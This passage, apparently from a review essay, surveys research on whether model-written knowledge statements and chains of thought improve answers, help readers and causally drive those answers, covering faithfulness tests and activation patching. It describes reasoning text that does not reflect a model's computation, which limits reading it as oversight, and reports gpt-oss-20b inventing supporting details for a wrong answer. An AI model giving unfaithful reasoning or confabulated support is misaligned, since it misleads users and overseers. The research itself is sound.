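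*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers a different explanation for the benefits of filler. The paper reports that long strings of punctuation placed before a question improved reasoning, and that adjusting the model's internal activity directly, without adding any text, reproduced the improvement. In that case, extra tokens could not have been the cause. But Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped on their tasks only when it came after the question, where the model can use it to work on that question. Filler may help in both ways, by changing the model's internal activity and by giving it extra tokens to use in working on the question.

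### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of reasoning also helps. They suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find, just as thinking of one thing can remind a person of another. They call this factual priming.

To test it, they applied the procedure from the earlier example of the tenth king of Nepal to both sets of questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the facts from its own reasoning and switched reasoning off. They first removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen, though the list could still mention either answer in another context. This is close to knowledge introspection in the early papers, except that the statements come from a longer chain of thought.

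The short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. It did considerably better than a control that repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." to the same length. The model did better still when it stayed in reasoning mode with the facts in place of its reasoning. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text.

Some answer leakage may remain. If the model has already settled on a person while reasoning, it will tend to write facts about that person, and these may point to the answer without stating it. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. This reduced the gain, but it was still considerably larger than with the control sentence. This is good evidence that related facts help. True facts about an unrelated subject would have been a better control, because the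 repeated sentence states that no useful information is available and so isn't quite neutral.

The triples in Ying and colleagues' experiment provide further evidence. According to a language model judge, more than 80% contributed facts that could not be derived from the material supplied with the question. More than half contained knowledge that the tested model did not produce when asked directly. But the triples were written after training, and training can improve recall even when a model doesn't write facts down. In *Beyond Reasoning*, models trained to answer directly correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions for which 128 attempts before training had not produced the right answer.

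### When the recalled facts are false

If true facts make the right answer easier to find, false ones might lead to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 samples of reasoning for each question and checked every fact extracted from them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a web search. They left out samples that contained no facts or facts they could not verify. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

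Difficult questions could lead a model to both state false facts and answer wrongly, so the researchers also compared samples with false facts to samples with only true ones for the same question. They included only questions with at least ten samples of each kind. For each question, they plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with only true ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers take as evidence that accuracy is consistently lower with false facts.

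This evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracies estimated from ten samples are noisy, and noise in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even if the true accuracies are equal. The average difference within each question would be easier to interpret. Under the checking prompt, a fact also counted as false if the search found no evidence for it, so some obscure but true facts may have been counted as false. Even a clear difference would not show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because an earlier mistake could cause both.

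Zhao, Hooi and Ng give an example in which false statements seem to reinforce a mistake. They asked gpt-oss-20b what year AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, had recognized someone. With little reasoning, the model declined to answer, but with more it suggested "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the wrong year. Across SimpleQA, 95% of the model's new false answers at higher effort were to questions it had previously declined, so much of the increase came from attempting more questions rather than from losing answers it had previously got right.

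Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system used only samples of reasoning that stated facts. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Requiring all the facts to be true raised it further, to 31.3% and 59.8%. But checking the facts required a web search, and a system that can search the web might as well search for the answer. The method may be more useful during training, as the researchers suggest, because a model rewarded for true statements could later answer without a search.

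### How reliable is the benefit?

Other researchers have found that reasoning helps models recall facts, but the benefit varies greatly. When Ma and Hewitt forced models to leave their reasoning empty, accuracy on factual questions fell by an average of 6.9 points. The drop was large for gpt-oss-20b but less than one point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved factual accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain was 2.3 points. The results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers attribute the losses largely to models declining to answer more often. The benefit was greatest for moderately hard questions and disappeared for the hardest ones. We would expect this if reasoning helps models find stored facts but cannot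 supply missing ones.

By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports a negligible benefit on recall tasks, whatever their difficulty. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also found little consistent improvement from longer reasoning. With o4-mini, more than eight times as much reasoning barely changed accuracy. Their findings are compatible with the Gemini results because they compared shorter with longer reasoning, and they acknowledge that some reasoning can still be better than none.

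The benefit may also depend on training. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned. Three Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to get an answer right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to get it right nearly every time. Reasoning seems mainly to have made their answers more varied. Most early work on knowledge introspection relied on models without this training, so results from current reasoning models may not explain the gains it reported.

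### What a reader can and cannot see

These experiments suggest that only part of the benefit of writing before answering comes from content a reader can inspect. A person can check a list of Nepalese kings and understand why it might help a model name the next one. Writing "Let me think." hundreds of times also improves answers, but a reader learns nothing from it. In the Pennington example, the model's ordinary reasoning was readable but contained no reason for choosing 2018.

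A true and relevant statement can help both through what it says and through the computation it allows. A reader cannot tell from the text how much each contributes. Computation probably matters less for a single short sentence like "Cows produce milk" than for reasoning that runs to hundreds of tokens, which is an advantage of short knowledge statements. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that we should understand reasoning text as a way for a model to carry the state of its computation from one step to the next. On this view, the text can carry that state without being an explanation, even if it reads like one.

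Computation that does not appear in a model's text may still be detectable in its internal states. Brauer and colleagues translated DeepSeek V3's and Kimi K2's internal states at the filler tokens into likely words and numbers, then asked another language model to interpret the results. This recovered the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age at death, in 82% to 94% of cases. Unlike most everyday questions, their tasks had clearly defined intermediate values. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which users of chat services do not have.

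## What can a reader learn from the stated knowledge, and correct through it?

A knowledge statement might help readers judge the answer or find a mistake, even if it didn't improve the answer. Liu and colleagues had specialists in language processing rate the statements from all three of their systems.

To study generated knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues had two experts rate up to 50 statements for each of two tests, NumerSense and QASC. All the statements chosen had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, but the experts did not know which. The experts called a statement helpful if it supported the correct answer, harmful if it contradicted that answer or supported another one, and neutral otherwise. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

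The experts judged 83% of the statements true and 72% helpful. Of the statements that had corrected an answer, they judged 93% helpful. Of those that had misled the model, they judged only 39% harmful, 40% neutral and 21% helpful. The experts could nearly always see why a statement had improved an answer, but they usually didn't see the harm in one that had made an answer worse, even with the correct answer in front of them. The overall figure of 72% implies that about seven in ten of the rated statements had corrected an answer, so the figures for misleading statements come from only about 30 examples.

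For Rainier, three experts rated statements from eight tests in a similar way. They judged 64% of the statements true and 25% false, and could not settle the rest, for example because they were ambiguous. They found 58% helpful and 24% harmful. Of 420 statements that had corrected an answer, they judged 84% helpful, and of 246 that had misled the answering model, they judged 62% harmful. Misleading statements were easier to recognise than in the earlier study, but the experts still did not judge more than a third of them to be harmful.

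The label "helpful" is generous in both studies because it includes statements that give away the answer. For example, the first study's instructions list "You take the subway back and forth to work five days a week" as a helpful statement for the question of how many days a week you may take the subway to work.

### How the choice of statements affects the ratings

The statements rated in these two studies were not typical of what a user would see. Liu and colleagues describe the Rainier sample only as up to 100 questions from each test, or 800 at most, yet 666 of the rated statements changed whether the answer was right, with 420 corrections and 246 new mistakes. In a random sample, those numbers would mean a gain of more than 20 points. Rainier's average gain on these tests was about four points, so the sample must contain far more changed answers than usual.

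In the selected cases, the answering model changed its answer once the statement was present, so we know that the statement had some effect. But the selection leaves out statements that changed nothing, which are likely to include many vague or repetitive ones. The 93% figure therefore measures how often people can make sense of a correction after it has happened, not how often a statement gives a good reason for an answer.

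The Crystal study gives a better idea of that because Liu and colleagues chose 100 examples at random, four from each of 25 tests. Three experts labelled every example, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. They compared each statement with the answer Crystal had given, even when that answer was wrong.

| Label | Share | Example of a statement | Crystal's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer in a non-trivial way | 34% | Audiences watch plays in auditoriums. | a crowd |
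| Trivially paraphrases the question and answer | 19% | Alpha particles are composed of two protons and two neutrons. | two neutrons |
| Related to the topic, but neither supports nor refutes any option | 31% | Iron particles are affected by heat. | the particles move more rapidly |
| Repeats the question | 5% | Circulating currents under the crust make the crustal plates move. (reworded) | molten rock |
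| Unrelated, or contradicts the answer | 11% | A calculator is used to calculate lengths. | a tape measure |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Crystal's reasoning has "good interpretability in the majority of cases", but their own labels hardly support this. A "related" statement, by definition, cannot be part of an argument for or against any option, so it doesn't explain why Crystal chose its answer. Without the related statements, the total is 53%, with a margin of error of about ten points because there were only 100 examples. That total also includes the trivial paraphrases, which are a form of answer leakage. A reader can look up whether alpha particles contain two neutrons, but the statement gives no further reason to believe that they do. Only a third of the statements supported the answer in the way that "Cows produce milk" does.

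All of these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. An expert who labels a statement as support would give it the same label if Crystal had not used it to produce its answer.

### Can a reader predict the model's answer?

A statement that explains a model's behaviour should help someone predict the model's answers, including wrong ones. This property is called simulatability. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of it that corrects for answer leakage.

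They start with an observer, called the simulator, who tries to predict the model's answer ŷ from the question x, first without the explanation e and then with it. The effect of one explanation is

effect = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts correctly and 0 if not. The effect is therefore 1 if the explanation makes a wrong prediction right, −1 if it makes a right prediction wrong, and 0 if it makes no difference.

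An explanation that just announces the answer would score well on this measure. To correct for this, the researchers also show the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator can still predict the answer, they count the explanation as leaking. They average the effects separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two averages equal weight:

score = ½ × (average effect when leaking + average effect when not leaking)

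Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. The simulator's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% with those 80 and falls from 60% to 55% with the other 20. The simple average is a gain of 27 points, but the corrected score weights the two groups equally, giving ½ × (35 − 5), or 15. This keeps the more common kind of explanation from deciding the result, but it doesn't treat leakage as a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of the explanations people wrote for CommonsenseQA leaked the answer.

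The researchers used a T5 model as the simulator and tested four ways of producing explanations with T5. The table gives their results for CommonsenseQA. In the row for people, the simulator predicted the answer a person had given.

| Who wrote the explanation, and when | Simulator's accuracy with it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model, before answering, with the explanation given to the answering step | 82.2% | 3.8 |
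| A model, one for each option, with all of them given to the answering step | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model, after answering | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model, without seeing the answer and without using the explanation to answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |

The simulator was most accurate with explanations written after the answer, but the corrected score was slightly negative. It evidently predicted so well because these explanations gave the answer away. The design in the second row, which Rajani and colleagues introduced, is the closest to knowledge introspection. Its score of 3.8 means that the explanations made the model's answers only a little easier to predict. Explanations that played no part in a model's answer made prediction harder.

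These results are for a small model from 2020, and the simulator was a T5 model rather than a person. As a check, three of the researchers played the simulator themselves on 600 examples. They often agreed with T5 about which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53), but less about which ones helped (0.29). People and models were each better at predicting the answers of their own kind. The scores are therefore only a rough guide to what a human reader would learn.

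Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not follow the corrected score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. People may likewise rate a knowledge statement highly mainly because it clearly agrees with the answer, so those ratings also call for caution.

### Do the statements help people answer correctly?

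A reader may care more about getting the right answer than about predicting the model. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model-generated rationale, and answer again. Five people answered each question, and the majority decided the result. The rationales came from two T5 models and GPT-3, which generated its rationales only after answering.

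The researchers called a rationale useful if people answered incorrectly before reading it and correctly afterwards. By this definition, 18% of the rationales on StrategyQA and 15% on OpenBookQA were useful. People answered incorrectly after reading 35% of the rationales on StrategyQA and 55% on OpenBookQA. In the remaining cases, they answered correctly both before and after reading.

Joshi and colleagues consider this far from satisfactory, but the percentages are low partly because people could already answer many of the questions. Everyone who started out wrong either corrected the answer or was still wrong at the end, so after reading the rationales, people must have corrected at least a third of the answers they first got wrong on StrategyQA, and more than a fifth on OpenBookQA. But some might have changed their answers on a second attempt without reading anything, and on a yes-or-no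 test like StrategyQA, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The "not useful" group also combines people whom the rationale misled with people it didn't help.

A rationale can help a reader answer correctly even if it is false. People corrected their answer to whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance after reading that the movement "began in the late 1600's" and that Capone was born in 1888. The Harlem Renaissance began in the twentieth century, so a reader who accepted this rationale would get the question right but learn a false date.

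Whether a model answered a question correctly was almost unrelated to whether its rationale would help people. The T5 model trained on the full StrategyQA training set was the most accurate on that test, at 67%, but only 15% of its rationales were useful. GPT-3 was right 60% of the time, and 20% of its rationales were useful. Systems like Rainier and Crystal are therefore not guaranteed to produce statements that help people, because their training rewards statements for improving a model's answers.

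Joshi and colleagues tried to reward usefulness more directly. They had noticed that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, such as rewordings of the original, so they rewarded a T5 model for rationales that helped another model answer such questions. The share of rationales that people found useful rose from 15% to 17%, and the share that left them with a wrong answer fell from 44% to 40%. The T5 model's own accuracy fell by two points.

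### When the answer is wrong

In these experiments, people saw only the rationale. Users of AI systems normally see an answer too, and a convincing rationale may make a wrong answer harder to reject.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. The explanations were similar to knowledge statements because they gave supporting details for the answer, and the researchers didn't assume that these details reflected how a model had reached it.

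Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Knowledge introspection is at a disadvantage here because it provides supporting details without a source. A reader can still look up a statement but has to find the evidence themselves.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with seeing no explanation. A visibly flawed explanation can therefore be better than none. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These arose naturally instead of being added to otherwise identical text, so other differences between the explanations could have contributed to the result.

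Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers. High school graduates judged solutions to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

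| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people more willing to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and showing both sides lowered it by about seven. But each rate comes from only about 100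 judgements, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have recorded how R1 reached its answer. When participants found the reasoning traces helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, because it tended to accompany wrong answers.

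It is unclear how far this applies to short statements about everyday facts. Most readers can judge "Cows produce milk" from their own knowledge, but the participants in this study faced long solutions to problems they mostly could not solve. A knowledge statement is probably most useful to a reader who can check it but would not have thought of it.

### Correcting a stated fact

If a system has a separate answering step, a reader who recognises a false statement can replace it and have the model answer again, rather than only reject the answer. The correction can help with later questions only if the system stores it.

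*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes such a system, called TeachMe. For each possible answer, TeachMe writes a short argument, called a proof, made of general facts. It then queries its language model on whether each fact is true, discards arguments containing facts the model doesn't confirm, and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument. A user who disagrees can mark a fact as false or add a missing one. TeachMe stores these corrections as sentences in a memory, without changing the language model's weights.

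In one example, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe incorporated this correction but still answered yes, now because "a magnet can attract copper". Once the user marked that statement as false, TeachMe changed its answer to no. When the user then asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the correction from its memory and answered correctly.

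The first correction didn't change the answer, but it revealed the underlying mistake. A person who saw only the answer "yes" would not have known whether TeachMe was wrong about pennies or about copper.

For each new question, TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question. It gives these to the model as background and also makes the model try arguments that begin with each one. To test this on a large scale, the researchers simulated a user who supplied the relevant fact whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, a test about how one quantity affects another. TeachMe was slightly less accurate than the same model answering directly (75.2% and 74.1%) before the corrections, and more accurate after them.

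Eight people from the researchers' own organisation also tried to teach TeachMe. Each corrected it on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 other questions about the same five facts rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for TeachMe and that depended on the facts being taught, so the gain would probably be smaller on a broader set.

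TeachMe sometimes improved its answer without using the correction sensibly, so counting improved answers alone would overestimate how well the teaching worked. The researchers examined some of the 41 improved answers and found that about 20% came with bad arguments that happened to score highest. In the larger simulated test, about a quarter of the improvements they examined depended on an irrelevant fact.

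A correction that helped with one question could also harm another. The fact "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate" helped TeachMe answer a question about how birds find locations. But TeachMe also retrieved it for a question about which animal breathes water through gills. The fact was irrelevant there, but it changed the scores just enough to switch the answer from salmon to penguins.

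More often, the search failed to retrieve a fact that was already in TeachMe's memory. This accounted for 54% of the failures the researchers examined in the simulated test. The underlying model still had its old beliefs, so a correction could help only when the search found it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected retrieval to become harder as the memory grew, and they had no method for resolving conflicts between facts taught by different users.

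Correcting false facts would also leave many misleading statements untouched. In the ratings for generated knowledge prompting, experts judged only 39% of the statements that misled the model to be harmful, and 86% of those harmful statements were false. Statements that were both recognisably harmful and false therefore made up about a third of the misleading ones. For the others, a reader might see that the answer was wrong without finding anything in the statement that obviously needed correction.

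## Does the answer change when the stated knowledge is changed?

When one of Rainier's statements changed UnifiedQA's answer, the statement must have caused the change, since nothing else was different. But its meaning may not have mattered. Extra text gives a model more computation, and a single word can make a related option more probable. In the 2021 example about an easel's legs, an association between "tripod" and three might have been enough to change the answer.

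To find out whether a statement's meaning affects the answer, researchers have to change the statement in several ways and compare the results. The table shows five such changes to Crystal's statement "Cows produce milk", with pork as the competing option.

| Intervention | If the answer depends on the statement's meaning | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the statement | The answer changes, unless the question alone is enough | The answer stays, or changes because there is less text |
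| Replace it with "Copper conducts electricity" | The model answers as it does after deletion | The model answers as it did with the original statement |
| Paraphrase it as "Dairy cattle give milk" | The answer stays | The answer may change if the exact wording mattered |
| Corrupt one fact: "Cows produce wool" | The answer changes or becomes less certain | The answer stays |
| Swap in a contrary statement: "Bacon comes from cows" | The answer switches to pork | The answer stays |

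Deleting the stated knowledge is the simplest intervention, but its results are the hardest to interpret. A model that has stored the fact that cows produce milk may give the same correct answer without the statement, even if it uses the statement when one is present. If the answer does change, the cause could be the missing knowledge or the loss of the computation that the extra text allowed. Replacing the statement with an unrelated sentence of the same length keeps that computation and removes only the relevant meaning, which was the purpose of the random-sentence controls in 2021.

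Corrupting one fact shows whether details matter, but none of the options fits "Cows produce wool", so a new answer might only reflect confusion. A contrary statement that points to another option gives a more specific prediction. If "Bacon comes from cows" changes the answer to pork and an unrelated sentence rarely does, the model probably used the statement's meaning. The statement doesn't contain the word "pork", so the model couldn't have copied it from there. If the answer stays the same, this test doesn't show whether the model ignored the statement or rejected it as false.

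With longer reasoning, experimenters must also decide what to do with the text after the changed sentence. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step, sₖ, with a step that contradicts it, s′ₖ, written as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and has the system regenerate everything after it. This lets the model correct the error. Keeping the later text fixed prevents that, but the later text may already contain the answer.

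Several sentences may also support the same answer, so deleting any one of them doesn't change it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those earlier steps altered. It calls steps that barely affect the answer "decorative".

### Effects through and around the statement

A question can influence a model's answer indirectly, through the statement the model writes first, and directly, as input to the answering step. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the two effects by pairing each question with a changed version. For example, the changed version of "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" replaced Vulcan with Neptune, and the reasoning for it included the fact that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea.

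Let q be the original question and k the text written for it, and let q′ and k′ be the changed question and its text. S is the share of cases in which the model gives the correct answer to the original question. Then

effect through the statement = S(q, k) − S(q, k′)

effect around the statement = S(q, k) − S(q′, k)

The first formula changes the text but not the question. If the model reads about Neptune and now answers yes to the question about Vulcan, the text has influenced its answer. The second formula changes the question but keeps the text about Vulcan. If the model answers yes about Neptune anyway, it got its answer from something other than the text. Both effects can be large in the same model.

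On StrategyQA, the effect on GPT-4's answers was 40.0 points through its written reasoning and 22.2 points by other routes. On grade-school mathematics, the effect was 21.0 points through the reasoning and 30.0 by other routes, partly because GPT-4 often treated the steps that had been swapped into its reasoning as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. ChatGPT depended much more on its written reasoning in mathematics, with an effect of 56.3 points through the reasoning and 1.0 by other routes.

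Paul and colleagues report in their summary that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time. This figure matches the average effect through the text on their three tests, but that effect is a fall in accuracy, not a count of changed answers. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 started with 93.5% of its answers correct, so a fall of 40 points means it abandoned at least 43% of its correct answers. GPT-4 therefore depended on the text more than the summary suggests, though still far from completely.

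### An invented example with 100 questions

This example uses invented numbers. For each of 100 questions, a system writes a plausible knowledge statement and then answers the question. Researchers have it answer again without the statement, with an unrelated sentence in its place, and with a contrary statement that supports a different option. The table groups the questions by what happens to the original answer.

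| Questions (invented) | Statement deleted | Unrelated sentence | Contrary statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | changes | changes | switches to the supported option |
| 6 | changes | stays | switches to the supported option |
| 12 | changes | stays | stays |
| 22 | stays | stays | switches to the supported option |
| 48 | stays | stays | stays |
| **Total changed** | **30** | **12** | **40** |

Deleting the stated knowledge changes 30 answers, but replacing it with an unrelated sentence leaves 18 of those answers unchanged. Those 18 depended on having some text in that position, but not on its meaning. Only the other 12 depended on the original statement or something like it.

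The contrary statement changes 40 answers, including 22 that stayed the same when the statement was deleted. The system could answer those 22 questions without a statement, but its answers still depended on the statement when it had one. Some of the 40 changes might have happened anyway. If the unrelated sentence changed four of those answers to the same options, we should attribute only 36 changes to the contrary statement's meaning.

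This system relies on its statements for 12%, 30% or 40% of its answers, depending on the test. For 48 questions, no test shows any effect. A reader sees a plausible statement next to each of the 100 answers and can't tell which answers rely on their statements.

### The anemometer, and how few direct tests there are

In the anemometer case, Crystal wrote a correct statement and then chose air pressure. Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure to incorporate the knowledge, but we can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the statement had any effect. If Crystal also chose air pressure when given an empty statement, the written statement probably had no effect. If it chose the correct option, wind speed, when given an empty statement, then the written statement led it to the wrong answer despite being true and relevant. Crystal's training makes this comparison for every statement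 to set the reward, but the published results are accuracies and expert labels, not counts of changed answers.

Few researchers have tried these interventions on knowledge statements specifically. Paul and colleagues compared the accuracy of Rainier and Crystal with that of their own system, but included neither when they tested how small trained models respond to altered reasoning. The experiment with facts extracted from Gemini's reasoning and users' corrections to TeachMe's facts both come close to such a test. Most of the evidence comes from chains of thought, where statements of fact are mixed with other text.

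### The 2023 tests on chains of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic. The model is long out of date, but later researchers have often used similar experiments. For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. In one experiment, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued its reasoning from there.

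They measured sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the answer always matched the one given with the original reasoning, wherever the cut or mistake came, and a score of 1 means it always differed.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
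| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC, challenging (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC, easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three school science tests, which are also the tests most like those used for knowledge statements, answers depended least on the reasoning. The complete reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on these tests, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) likewise found that answers on OpenBookQA were the least sensitive to cuts in the reasoning, however the researchers prompted the model to reason.

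The science results don't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because it could answer most of these questions without any. Mistakes test this better than cuts because they give the model a reason to change its answer, and the model was more sensitive to mistakes than to cuts on every test. But an unchanged answer could also mean that the model corrected the mistake as it continued. Some of the altered sentences may not have contained a real mistake, since Lanham and colleagues estimate that the method produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time.

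The table also shows that accuracy gains poorly predict whether answers depend on the reasoning text. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest sensitivity. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by almost five points, but answers depended on it more there than on OpenBookQA, where it raised accuracy.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on almost all the tests, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from its exact wording. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without the reasoning. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers, so their experiments can provide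 evidence against particular kinds of unfaithfulness but can't establish that the reasoning is faithful.

### Changing facts in newer models

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that resembles knowledge introspection. A model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, then gives a verdict on the claim. A fixed rule determines which verdict the answers imply. The researchers changed some answers so that the rule implied the opposite verdict, then asked the model for its verdict again.

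On average, the 12 models gave verdicts that matched their own answers for 70% of claims before the change, but for only 46% both before and after it (the paper's text gives 72% and 49%, which don't match the averages of its table). For about a quarter of the claims, the verdict matched the answers before the change but not after it. A reader who saw only the original output would have found nothing wrong in these cases. The models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without the intermediate questions, so they often had another way to reach a verdict.

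The other tests suggest that models use intermediate text more when they need it. In one, a model graded chemistry answers by marking the items in a rubric and adding up their points. Llama-3.1-70B's grade matched its marks 70% of the time before the marks were changed, and 64% of the time both before and after. In another, models traced the steps of a short computer program and predicted its output, which a capable model can also work out directly from the program. The prediction of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its trace 74% of the time before the trace was changed, but only 16% of the time both before and after.

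A model might also fail to update its answer because it can't apply the rule. When Somov and colleagues had models pass the changed text to a program that applied the rule for them, most of the inconsistency disappeared, so the models could read and copy the changes. We can't tell from this result whether they had previously ignored the changes or had tried to use them and failed, although the researchers think the stronger models were bypassing the program traces.

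Models also followed changes that introduced an error more often than changes that corrected one, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix an answer by fixing the facts behind it. However, the corrections were for questions the model had already answered wrongly, and these were probably harder. The difference was smallest on the fact-checking test. The researchers tested only open models and turned off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen models, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

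Answers depend on the written facts much more when the model has no stored knowledge to use instead. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about entities with made-up names. To answer each question, the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name it reached at each step. When the researchers replaced one of these names with another that led to a different answer, the model gave that answer in 88.2% of cases.

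They also changed the model's internal activity without changing the text, using a technique called activation patching. At the position of the written name, they inserted the internal states from a run in which the model had written the other name. The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the states at a random position. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on it, so results from such edits should be treated as upper bounds.

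This conclusion matters less for knowledge introspection, where the answering step is supposed to depend on the statement. Changing the words directly tests whether it does. Patching may also be imperfect, since it produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases when the researchers applied it to the original fact in the prompt.

Results for longer chains varied between models. Qwen3-4B depended on its written steps about equally for short and long chains, but the patching result for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. Paul and colleagues had found a similar decline for Llama-3-70B in mathematics, where the effect through the text fell from 67 points with two steps to 37.5 with six.

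Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, got a very different result for Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA. They replaced the internal states at the reasoning text with states from a run without reasoning and measured D, the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. They then did the same at random positions outside the reasoning to get C, and calculated

score = (D − C) / (D + C), or 0 if this is negative

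A score near 1 means that the reasoning positions mattered much more than the others. The score is set to 0 when both falls are tiny, and bypass is 1 minus the score. Qwen3-4B's average score over all its layers was 0.00, and the highest average for any of the 11 models was 0.12.

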